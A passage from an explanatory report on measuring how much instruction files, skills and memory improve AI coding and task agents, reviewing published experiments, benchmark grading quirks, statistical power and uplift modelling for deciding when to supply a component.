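| 100 tasks, 6 runs per arm | 1,200 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
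| 200 tasks, 3 runs per arm | 1,200 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 tasks, 30 runs per arm | 6,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Doubling the repeats is almost as good as doubling the tasks when the effect is similar on every task. If the effect varies widely, adding new tasks is clearly better, and more repeats help little once w/k is well below v.

For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are never worse than repeats. With R runs in total, the squared standard error is 2(w + kv)/R, which is smallest at one run per arm. But tasks also cost something to prepare. Someone at the billing company has to restore each old version of the code and check that the tests work. If preparing a bug costs as much as c extra pairs of runs, the best number of repeats is

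k = sqrt(c × w / v)

With c = 10, this gives about 22 repeats when v is 0.01 and 7 when v is 0.09. One run per arm is better only when adding a task takes almost no resources. A company that has already used all its suitable bugs can only add repeats.

The limited evidence suggests that v is often small compared with w. Wang compared two training versions of one model on real coding tasks and found that differences between tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as run-to-run variation did. Squaring that ratio makes w about 36 times v, so if w is 0.5, v would be about 0.014. The ratio may differ when comparing one model with and without memory, and v would be larger if the memory helped the agent fix some bugs but hindered it on others.

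*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* tests more directly how much repeated runs help. The experimenters added artificial effects of known size to real runs of one agent. With six runs per arm, their test detected a 3-point effect every time and a 2-point effect 74.5% of the time. A standard test on one run per arm detected the 3-point effect 29.5% of the time and the 2-point effect 12.8% of the time.

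Three repeats can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they give little information about any one task. Zhang calculates that if an agent passes every task half the time with or without the component, about 34% of the tasks will have a lower pass rate with the component after three runs per arm, even though it harmed none of them. Adding more tasks won't reduce that share.

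## What have experiments found on instruction files, skills and memory?

Experimenters have compared agents with and without instruction files, skills and memory, and the results vary widely. Instruction files have hardly changed success rates. Skills raised the average score by 16.6 points on one benchmark and by 0.3 on another. Memory has been decisive on some tasks but made no difference on others. Much of this variation seems to come from how the experimenters chose the tasks and the components.

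### Instruction files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files on 438 coding tasks with four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter open model. Of these tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues in popular Python projects that had no instruction files. The other 138 form a new set, CTXBENCH, from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried each task once without a file and once with a file that it had generated using its own setup command. On CTXBENCH it also tried each task with the developers' file. Averaged over the four agents, the success rates were:

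| Tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| CTXBENCH | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

None of the differences from "no file" is statistically significant. Agents scored 4.2 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), but Holm's correction for the four comparisons would raise that p-value to 0.15. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2 points on CTXBENCH, so the true effect of a developers' file could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

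The files had a clearer effect on cost. Generated files made the average task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on CTXBENCH, and developers' files added up to 19%. The agents followed the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Most of the files contain an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini also wasted steps looking for an instruction file already in its context.

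Two features of CTXBENCH probably reduced the benefit it could measure from the files. An agent succeeds if its code passes the tests, so a file can get the agent to follow the project's conventions without affecting the score. The task descriptions are also unusually complete, because a model wrote them with access to the accepted fix. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without any file rose from 57% to 71%.

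Khatri also found no detectable effect in 288 runs on three projects. Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex's was 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect (see the previous section).

Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests, to see whether an instruction file could have helped them pass. In one, the agent had built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug, and in another it knew the relevant rule but connected the check wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill at implementation rather than knowledge of the project. In 36 further runs on two such tasks, the file never got an agent to pass a task it had been failing consistently. Claude Code passed one of the two tasks in two out of three runs without the file and in one out of three with it. Two tasks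 is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible for bugs of this kind.

### Do instruction files save time or waste it?

Khatri reports that Lulla and colleagues (2026) found that instruction files shortened running time and reduced the number of tokens that Codex wrote. This seems to conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, in which instruction files raised costs. Khatri suggests that the results differ because Lulla's experiment used Codex and Gloaguen's used Claude, and a task that is borderline for one agent may not be for the other.

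That can't be right as it stands, because two of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested were versions of Codex, and their costs rose too. With GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite, a generated file raised the cost per task from $0.32 to $0.43. Also, borderline tasks matter for pass rates, but the conflict is about time and tokens, which can change even on a task that the agent always passes.

The results may conflict partly because the studies used different measures. The model rereads the instruction file at every step, so the cost can rise even if the agent writes less. But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents took more steps, and that the two GPT models used 2% to 22% more reasoning tokens.

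A better explanation may be the files' guidance on testing. In Khatri's study, the instruction file for a compiler called opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt took 23% less time. This covers only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex did not speed up. Still, Gloaguen and colleagues found that advice to test more raised costs, as expected. When they cut the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on CTXBENCH, with no significant change in success.

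### Skills: 16.6 points or 0.3?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills written by people on 87 tasks in eight fields, from chemistry to finance. They used 18 combinations of model and scaffold and aimed for three runs per task in each condition. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. However, the ten tasks that benefited most improved by 67 points on average and accounted for 7.7 points of the 16.6-point overall gain.

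By contrast, Han and colleagues found that 98 public software skills had almost no effect on average. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it, and the change was less than a point for each of the four combinations of agent and model. In 69% of the pairs, the score was the same with and without the skill. The score differed by 50 points or more in 240 pairs, but 122 of these were gains and 118 were losses, and ordinary variation between runs could produce that split by itself.

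A few skills clearly changed the result. One explains how to use Viper, a library for reading configuration settings. All 40 runs with this skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. Agents that didn't use Viper often wrote their own code for loading settings, which passed the agents' tests but failed the hidden ones. This skill produced the 17.7-point gain mentioned in the previous section. The most harmful skill, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the share of checks passed by 17.0 points.

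A skill can do harm when it nearly matches the task. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill had a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different location. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill, but failed 14 of them with it because it copied the template's location.

Han and colleagues consider misplaced files a recurring sign of harm. In 39 of the 118 large losses, the run with the skill left a file missing or in the wrong place, while the run without it never did in any of the 118. But the run with the skill did much worse in all these pairs, so it is naturally the one with the missing file. Counting missing files in the 122 large gains as well would show whether skills make the problem more common.

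They also found that a skill's effect with one combination of agent and model barely predicted its effect with another, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21. But with one run per condition on ten tasks, chance would pull these correlations towards zero even if the true effects were identical. The results for a skill for the testing tool Vitest are better evidence that the combination matters. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini installed the tools it needed to run the tests in four of the ten tasks. With the skill, it installed them in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations already installed the tools in nine or ten tasks without the skill, which had no consistent effect on them.

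### What is in the SkillsBench gain?

Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks if results with and without skills showed no measurable difference. This filter is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skills, but the average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than it would be on tasks chosen without the filter.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) checked the benchmark's source code and reanalysed 8,769 of its public runs. Their data cover 83 of the tasks and a somewhat different set of agents, and the average gain was 17.6 points. On three tasks, they found that the grader enforced a rule that appeared in the skill but not in the task's instructions.

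In one of these, the agent has to find an earthquake and calculate a distance to within 0.01 km. The answer depends on which map projection the agent uses, and only the skill names the right one. Zhang and Long gave the official grader three answers that identified the same earthquake but used different methods for the distance. Only the answer that used the skill's projection passed.

Another task requires a spreadsheet with formulas. The grader reads only the results stored in the file, and the software libraries that agents use often save a formula without its result. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. Zhang and Long submitted two spreadsheets with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three. The remaining task concerns floods but does not define a flood, and the skill supplies the definition.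 For this task, Zhang and Long read the code but did not test the grader.

Skills raised the average score on these three tasks from 4.5% to 73.0%. The tasks make up 4% of the comparisons but 17% of the total gain, and without them the average gain is 15.3 points. Some of the gain on the three tasks may be real help, since the skills also contain other guidance, but there may be more such tasks, because Zhang and Long have not yet examined the two with the next largest gains. Li and colleagues themselves list file formats that the grader requires among the features of the most successful skills.

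Whether this kind of gain counts depends on what the team wants to know. If the billing company's tests enforce a rounding rule that only the memory store records, the store helps the agent pass. In a benchmark, the author could add the missing rule to the task's instructions, and the skill would then help less. Zhang and Long have published corrected instructions for the three tasks but have not run agents on them.

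The "no-skill" baseline also wasn't always free of skills. Li and colleagues used the OpenHands scaffold, which comes with its own skills, in 15 of their 18 combinations. The benchmark's maintainers extracted the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs. These prompts listed 48 built-in skills in 155 of the 184 runs with task skills and in 4 of the 6 "no-skill" runs. The comparison still measures what the task's skills add, but in many runs the agent was also shown dozens of irrelevant ones. For three models run in both OpenHands and their maker's own scaffold, the average gain was 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the maker's scaffold. The built-in skills may not be the reason, since the scaffolds differ in many other ways.

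Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of equal length, and they acknowledge that some of the gain could come from more context of any kind.

### Did any of the skills do harm?

The average pass rate was lower with skills than without them on 13 of Li and colleagues' tasks. Zhang and Long used a permutation test to check whether these losses could be due to chance. They set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 10% of the effects they flagged as significant would be false. Thirty tasks had a significant gain and none had a significant loss. Even before correction for multiple tests, the smallest p-value among the tasks with a lower average was 0.14.

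This is weak evidence that the skills are safe. In 60% of agent-task pairs, the agent never passed without the skill, so its score couldn't fall. With at most three runs per condition, the test could reliably detect only average losses of more than about 24 to 30 points on a task.

Zhang and Long therefore set aside one run from each condition, used the remaining runs to pick out combinations in which the skill seemed to do harm, and checked these against the runs set aside. The average loss was 55.6 points in the runs used for picking but only 6.9 in the runs set aside (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.9). So some skills do harm some agents on some tasks, but three runs are far too few to tell which. Withholding skills based on such results brought no significant improvement in the runs set aside.

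In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in three scaffolds, and give an example of how a skill can do harm. The skill for an exam-scheduling task recommends integer programming, and Zhang and Long calculated that its version needs about 245,000 yes-or-no variables. A DeepSeek model in the Codex scaffold passed all three runs without the skill and ran out of time in all three with it. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the skill, although in one of them its integer program also failed to finish and it switched to a simpler method. Across the agents in Zhang and Long's data, however, runs on this task timed out about as often without the skill (23 of 46) as with it (25 of 46).

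Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations that Cheng and colleagues tested, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. The agents with skills also got an explicit instruction to use them, so the gain includes the effect of that instruction. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that whether a skill helps can depend on the combination.

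Their counts don't establish that, because chance can easily produce the same pattern. If an agent passes a task half the time with or without the skill, three runs per condition will show an apparent loss 34% of the time (see the previous section) and an apparent gain just as often. Over nine such combinations, the task will show at least one of each about 95% of the time. If the pass rate is 10% throughout, the figure is still about 75%. Only tasks that agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail are unlikely to show both, so 32 mixed tasks out of 87 is not surprising.

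### Skills from a marketplace and from past runs

The SkillsBench skills came with their tasks, whereas most developers have to find a skill or make one. Cheng and colleagues simulated this search on the 23 tasks that came with exactly one skill. They took 37,596 English-language skills with at least 100 downloads from two public collections, and had a search system and a language model rank them by relevance to each task.

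| Agent | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked public skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

The benchmark's own skills added 10.1 points on average and the public ones 4.8. Each figure in the table comes from only 69 runs, so the difference is uncertain. The public skills may have helped less because a skill on the right topic can leave out the hard part of the task. For a task on cleaning up laboratory data, the top-ranked skill was a converter for medical units. It only works if the original unit is known, but working out the unit was part of the task. The second-ranked skill had rules for spotting implausible values and standardising units. Cheng and colleagues reranked the top five skills by how many of the required operations each one supported.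 Using the new first choices instead of the old ones led to three or four more passes out of 69 runs, which is a promising but very small gain.

Kang and colleagues had a model write skills from records of earlier runs. The runs were on two benchmarks, one of business support requests and one of professional work such as legal memos, although the paper's title refers to "production traces". The best of six methods raised the pass rate on the support tasks by 3.8 points from a baseline of 48.9%, and another method raised it on the professional tasks by 1.6 points from 26.6%. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, but they don't account for picking the best of six methods. The baseline runs for most of the tasks were also older and may not be comparable.

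Their comparison between methods avoids the problem of the older baseline, because both sides have skills. On the support tasks, scores were 3.1 points higher when the model that wrote the skills knew which earlier runs had succeeded. Without that information, none of the skills produced a clear average gain on either benchmark. The billing company can therefore write skills from bugs whose tests show whether the fix worked, but it should expect less from skills written from runs that nobody has checked.

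Asking an agent to write its own skill just before a task seems to be worse than giving it no skill. Li and colleagues tried this with three combinations, and pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence, and writing them took effort away from the task. Unlike the model in Kang and colleagues' experiment, these agents had no earlier runs to learn from.

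### Memory, when the task needs it and when it doesn't

In Xu and colleagues' coding runs, memory changed the pass rate by no more than 0.4 points. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, instead built tasks that an agent can't do without memory. For example, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund, but the agent must not pay it yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the agreed amount, which does not appear in the new request or in any of its tools. A program checks that the agent can't get the answer from either source.

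GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on these tasks without memory, but with it succeeded on 55% to 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the memory system and the kind of work. The zero baseline is a result of the design, so these gains don't show how much memory would add to ordinary work.

The differences between memory systems are more useful to a team. In the hardest tasks, a fact changes, for instance because the customer negotiates a new amount. On these tasks, a search that used an embedding model led to success rates from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of work. The search returned the old and new amounts together, without showing which was current. Even when the results included the latest value, GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. Two systems that replace old information did better. Success rates were 70% to 100% with a store of separate facts, and 80% to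 100% with a summary that a model rewrites after every session.

Success rates can also understate how well a memory system works. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full record of the earlier sessions, it completed only 75% of the tasks with a changed refund, while three weaker models completed all of them. Opus had found the right amount, but it asked for a supervisor's approval because the amount rested only on the customer's claim. The test counts asking for approval as a failure, although many companies would prefer it.

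Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) studied the more ordinary case of an agent doing many tasks in the same environment in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including 22 issues in one code repository and 44 faulty queries to one database. Its memory was a record of its earlier attempts and their results. With the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep, the average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%.

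They compared this with storing experience in the model's weights. One method, GRPO, trains the model towards whichever of its attempts at a task scored best. Adding GRPO to the memory raised the success rate only slightly further, to 51.6%. With memory alone, the agent looked things up less often but tended to skip checks that the current task needed. Adding GRPO partly restored those checks.

Mirtaheri and colleagues scored only the agent's first round of attempts at each test task, before anything from that task entered the memory or the weights, so all the help came from related tasks. But few companies have a memory this good. The agent made 16 attempts at a time, a grader scored each one, and the memory kept either the best attempt or a successful one. To build a similar memory, the billing company would need reliable tests for each bug and would have to pay for the extra attempts.

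The baseline matters as much for memory as for skills. Both Mirtaheri et al. and Mishra & Mishra report gains over an agent with no memory. The gains could be much smaller if the baseline were a plain search over the same records, as they were for Mem0 in Wang's *MemDelta*.

### Why do the results differ so much?

One explanation is that a component helps only when it contains something the agent needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the rest of the documentation from the CTXBENCH projects after the agents had generated their instruction files. The generated files had not helped before, but now they raised the success rate by 2.7% on average. The researchers left out Claude Code to save money and reported no significance test, so this result is only suggestive, but it fits the others. Mishra and Mishra's agents had no other way to find the refund,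 and half of the agents without the Viper skill never considered using the library. Xu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could usually solve the tasks where memory seemed to help even without it.

Task difficulty explains only part of the difference between these results. The SkillsBench agents had more room to improve, since they failed two-thirds of their runs without skills, while Han and colleagues' agents passed 77% of the checks. But skills closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score in SkillsBench, and the same proportion would have added 6 points in Han and colleagues' experiment instead of 0.3. This comparison is rough because SkillsBench counts whole tasks and Han and colleagues count individual checks. In 1,398 of Han and colleagues' pairs, the agent failed at least one check without the skill and passed exactly the same checks with it.

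On present evidence, hidden grading rules also explain only part of the gap, since removing the three affected tasks lowers the SkillsBench gain by 2.3 points.

The model and scaffold affect the size of the gain within a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from the SkillsBench skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged across scaffolds from 24% to 42% without skills and from 44% to 54% with them, so skills partly compensated for weaker scaffolds. But these differences can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. All 27 combinations of model and scaffold that ran the SkillsBench tasks gained at least 4 points, while none of the four that Han and colleagues tested gained as much as 1.

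That leaves the choice of tasks and skills as the most likely main cause. SkillsBench pairs each task with skills that suit it, and its maintainers dropped tasks where skills made no difference. When Cheng and colleagues kept the tasks but replaced the skills with public ones, the gain fell by about half. Han and colleagues started from public skills and don't describe any screening for an effect. Their figure is probably the better guide for a company installing a public skill for software work, though it may overstate the gain because a model wrote the tasks to exercise each skill.

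Before it runs an experiment, the billing company can roughly estimate how much a memory store could help by reading a sample of failed runs, as Khatri did, and counting those that seem to have failed because the agent lacked a fact that the notes could contain. If this happens on 4 bugs in every 100, even a perfect memory store would raise the pass rate by only about 4 points, and the company would need a very large experiment to detect the gain.

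## On which tasks does a component help?

An average uplift near zero can come from a component that does nothing, or from one that helps on some tasks and does harm on others. If the billing company could tell which bugs its memory store helps with, it could attach notes to those bugs and leave them out elsewhere. To do that, it needs the conditional uplift, which is the uplift for tasks of a given kind:

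uplift(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X is what the scaffold knows about a task before the run starts, such as the module named in the bug report. It can't include anything that happens during the run, because by then the scaffold must already have decided whether to use the component.

### Customers who would have bought anyway

Marketers worked on this problem long before anyone built AI agents. Radcliffe and Surry (2011), in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, trace their own interest in it to about 1996. Companies that mailed offers to customers usually chose whom to mail with a "response model", which predicts who will buy after getting the offer. An uplift model instead predicts how much the offer changes the chance of buying:

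response model: P(buys | x, mailed)

uplift model: P(buys | x, mailed) − P(buys | x, not mailed)

US Bank made a profit by mailing an offer to all its customers. Mailing only the 30% that a response model ranked highest produced almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales that came from mailing everyone. In another case, a mobile phone company's campaign to keep its customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. When the company contacted only the 30% that an uplift model selected, the share fell below 8%. Radcliffe and Surry developed uplift software commercially, so these are probably some of its better results.

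Stochastic Solutions' *uplift modelling for selling*, a paper from Radcliffe's company, gives names to four groups of customers, which correspond to four kinds of task:

| Marketing name | Without the component | With the component | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Fails | Passes | Helped |
| Sleeping dog | Passes | Fails | Harmed |
| Sure thing | Passes | Passes | Succeeds anyway |
| Lost cause | Fails | Fails | Fails anyway |

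Uplift is the share of tasks helped minus the share harmed. The pass rates with and without the component don't determine these shares. If the agent passes 50% of tasks without memory and 60% with it, memory may help on 10% and harm none, or help on 50% and harm 40%. Choosing when to use memory, instead of always using it, can't raise the pass rate in the first case but could raise it by up to 40 points in the second.

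Because results vary from run to run, a single pair of runs can put a bug in the wrong group. If the agent fixes a bug 40% of the time without memory and 70% of the time with it, 12% of such pairs will make memory look harmful.

Sure things and lost causes both have an uplift of zero, but they call for different decisions. *Beyond Gain* (2026) studies when to retire a skill because the model no longer needs it. In one of its test libraries, the model scored perfectly both with and without 82 of the skills, and scored zero both with and without another 18. A rule that retires every skill with a small gain would remove all 100. For the 18, a team using this rule would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to do the job, when it fails with or without the skill.

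### Estimating conditional uplift

If there are only a few kinds of task, a team can run a randomised experiment and compare pass rates within each kind. When tasks are described by many features, such as the module, the length of the report and the number of matching notes, most combinations will have only a run or two, so the team has to fit a statistical model.

The two-model method fits one model to the runs with memory and another to the runs without it, each predicting whether a run passes. For a new bug, the estimated uplift is the predicted pass rate with memory minus the predicted pass rate without it.

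Radcliffe and Surry say that subtracting the predictions of two separately fitted models rarely works well on real marketing data. Each model is fitted to predict the outcome, and the features that matter most for the outcome may not be the ones that matter for uplift. Their example has 64,000 invented customers with two features, x and y, each between 0 and 99. The average outcome is x/2 without treatment and x/2 + y/20 + 3 with it. So x changes the outcome by up to about 50 but doesn't affect the uplift, which varies with y by only about 5. When they fitted a decision tree to each group, the two trees had the same structure because x dominates both outcomes, so subtracting one from the other reveals little about y. In agent data, task difficulty could easily dominate the outcome in the same way.

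Another approach, which *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) also draws on, is to calculate a transformed outcome for each run and fit a single model to it:

Z = Y(T − e) / (e(1 − e))

Here T is 1 if the run had memory and 0 if it did not, and e is the propensity. A run with memory therefore gets Y/e, and a run without it gets −Y/(1 − e). Among tasks of one kind, a share e of the runs has memory, so the average of Z is

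e × E[Y(1)]/e − (1 − e) × E[Y(0)]/(1 − e) = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

When a fair coin decides whether the agent gets memory, Z is 2 for a pass with memory, −2 for a pass without it and 0 for a failure. The average of Z is the uplift, even though no single value is. A model that predicts Z from x therefore estimates the conditional uplift.

The formula also works on the log of 200 bugs from the first section, where memory looked 26 points worse overall. For the 100 easy bugs, e is 0.2 and the values of Z add up to 18/0.2 − 64/0.8 = 10. For the 100 hard ones, e is 0.8 and they add up to 24/0.8 − 4/0.2 = 10. Dividing each sum by 100 gives the correct uplift of 10 points for both kinds.

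The main drawback is noise. With a fair coin and pass rates of 60% and 50%, the average of Z has more than twice the variance of a simple comparison of the two arms. Subtracting the overall pass rate of 55% from Y before applying the formula leaves the expected value of Z unchanged and removes the excess variance.

Conditional uplift always takes more data to estimate than average uplift. If the company splits its bugs into four equal groups, the standard error for each group will be about twice that for all the bugs together.

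### Reading an uplift curve

Suppose the company tests memory on 400 bugs, 100 of each of four kinds, and gives the agent memory for a randomly chosen half of each kind. The notes explain how to set up the tests, but they are out of date for a module the engineers have just rewritten.

| Kind of bug | Passed with memory | Passed without memory | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test setup | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | +30 points |
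| Typos | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 |
| Race conditions | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0 |
| Rewritten module | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −10 points |

An uplift curve shows how much the company would gain by using memory only on the bugs at the top of a ranking. Each point on the curve is the total outcome among the top-ranked cases with the treatment minus the total among those without it (*Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing*, 2018). For the setup bugs, this is 35 − 20 = 15 extra fixes per 50 bugs, or 30 per 100. The table gives the extra fixes among all 400 bugs for three rankings and for a random choice.

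| Share of bugs given memory | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by pass rate with memory | Ranked by failure rate without memory | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| 75% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the tasks are ranked by uplift, the curve rises over the setup bugs, stays flat over the typos and race conditions, and falls over the rewritten module. The company gets the most fixes by using memory only for setup bugs, 10 more than if it used memory for everything.

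Ranking tasks by their pass rate with memory repeats US Bank's mistake, because it puts the typos first, and the agent would have fixed those without memory. Ranking tasks by their failure rate without memory puts the race conditions first, which the notes can't help with, followed by the rewritten module, where the notes do harm.

Radcliffe and Surry summarise a curve by its Qini, the area between the curve and the straight line for random choice. With the share of bugs measured from 0 to 1, the Qini is 15 for the ranking by uplift, 5 for the ranking by pass rate with memory and −5 for the ranking by failure rate without memory.

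The company should not treat every bend in the curve as a real effect. The loss on the rewritten module, for example, has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. A ranking will also look better than it is if the company tests the ranking on the same runs used to build it.

### How much does predicting uplift add?

Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, compared predicting success with predicting uplift on 25,870 test questions. Llama 3.1 8B drafted an answer without retrieval. The system then retrieved five passages, and a policy decided whether to keep the draft or have the model revise it using the passages. The researchers generated both the draft and the revision for every question and had a larger model grade them.

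Revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of the drafts, depending on the retrieval method, and changed 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. Revising every draft was therefore much better than revising none. A policy that perfectly chose which drafts to revise would avoid the new errors and gain another 3.1 to 3.3 points.

A model trained to predict the effect of revision gained 1.10 to 1.33 points over always revising. It still selected revision for 38% to 46% of the drafts that revision made worse. A model trained in the same way to predict only whether the draft was correct gained 0.58 to 1.11 points. Predicting the effect was better by 0.23 to 0.68 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three retrieval methods.

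Predicting success works fairly well here because revision can't spoil a wrong answer. If the draft is probably wrong, revising it is safe, even when it is unlikely to help. Predicting success works less well when each use of a component costs money or when a team can use it on only some tasks.

The two-model method also worked better than Radcliffe and Surry's experience would suggest. Predicting the correctness of the draft and of the revision separately led to slightly better decisions (by 0.13 points on average) than directly predicting whether revision would correct the draft, spoil it or leave its correctness unchanged. But Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had about 135,000 training questions with both outcomes known, and few teams will have that much data for an agent.

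Changing the baseline affected the result more than improving the prediction did. The policy scored more than 2 points higher when it could choose between the draft and a fresh answer written from the passages than when it chose between the draft and a revision. Adding revision as a third option brought no significant gain.

### Choosing a set of memories, or none

Liang and colleagues' UpliftMem uses a model of conditional uplift to choose an agent's memories. For each task, a similarity search finds 50 candidates. A small model then predicts the uplift of sets of up to five memories, compared with giving the agent none. It scores whole sets because memories can complement or contradict each other. The system builds sets one memory at a time and returns the set with the highest predicted uplift. The empty set has an uplift of zero by definition, so if every other set it considers scores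 below zero, the agent gets no memory.

The model learns from pairs of runs on the same task, one with a set of memories and one without. The training label for each pair is the difference between the two runs' scores, using the score described in the first section, which combines success and cost.

Learning only from the sets that the system chooses would create a positivity problem. If the model underestimates a set, the system will seldom try it, and the model will seldom get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Liang and colleagues therefore pay for extra training runs, called probes, and choose the ones most likely to improve a decision. For a choice between two sets, the value of a probe is

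value = s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × Φ(−m/s)]

Here m is the predicted gap between the sets' uplifts, s is how much the new result is likely to move that prediction, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. When s = 0.1, a probe is worth 0.040 if the two sets are tied, but less than 0.001 if one leads by 0.2, because the result is then very unlikely to change the choice. The system runs a probe only if it is worth more than the resources it uses.

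Liang and colleagues tested UpliftMem on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and coding (BigCodeBench). They compared it with the same agent without memory and with ten other ways of supplying memories, including choosing them at random. The success rates were:

| Tasks | Agent's model | No memory | Best of the ten others | UpliftMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | Qwen3-4B | 43.1% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
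| ALFWorld, seen | Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| ALFWorld, unseen | Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| ALFWorld, unseen | Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3-4B | 31.9% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 40.4% | 42.7% | 42.7% |

UpliftMem is first or tied for first in every row, but with the larger model it adds only 2 to 3 points over no memory on three of the four sets of tasks. On BigCodeBench with the larger model, random memories did just as well. The option of using no memory matters because on WebShop, with the larger model, nine of the ten other methods did worse than no memory, and random memories cut the success rate to 29.8%.

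The systems in this table also differ in the memories they store, so Liang and colleagues ran a second test that changed only the retrieval. They used MemSyco-Bench, which checks whether an agent goes along with its memories when it shouldn't. Across five memory stores, UpliftMem raised accuracy at deciding when to rely on memory from 41.7% to 66.5% with the smaller model and from 44.4% to 68.8% with the larger one. Scoring each memory separately reached 57.5% and 60.0%, and choosing probes at random reached 55.9% and 54.9%. The baseline was each store's usual retrieval, so these gains don't measure uplift over having no memory.

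The predictions carried over unevenly to new kinds of task. Liang and colleagues left one of the benchmark's five task types out of training and tested the smaller model on it. Accuracy was between 0.4 and 20.3 points lower than when training included all five. An old uplift model may therefore no longer apply when a company starts using its agent for a new kind of work.

### Retrievers that can abstain

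Other systems from 2026 can also decide to provide no memory, but only some of the evidence comes from running agents.

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate memory model that either writes a hint for the agent or abstains. For each training task, the agent runs once without a hint and several times with different hints. If it does better without one, the memory model learns to abstain on similar tasks. On held-out web tasks from the WebArena benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 27.1% of the time alone, 31.4% with hints retrieved from a store and 43.1% with Mem-π. Without these paired runs in training, Mem-π's success rate fell to 38.3%. The training improves the hints as well as the decision to give them, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of abstaining.

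Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the tasks that were easiest for the agent alone and 13% of the hardest. Wang and colleagues report that success rose by 9.7 points on the hardest tasks and 1.3 on the easiest. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 16 points, because an average can't exceed the largest gain in any group. The pattern could also be partly an artefact if the same runs were used to sort the tasks by difficulty and as the baseline.

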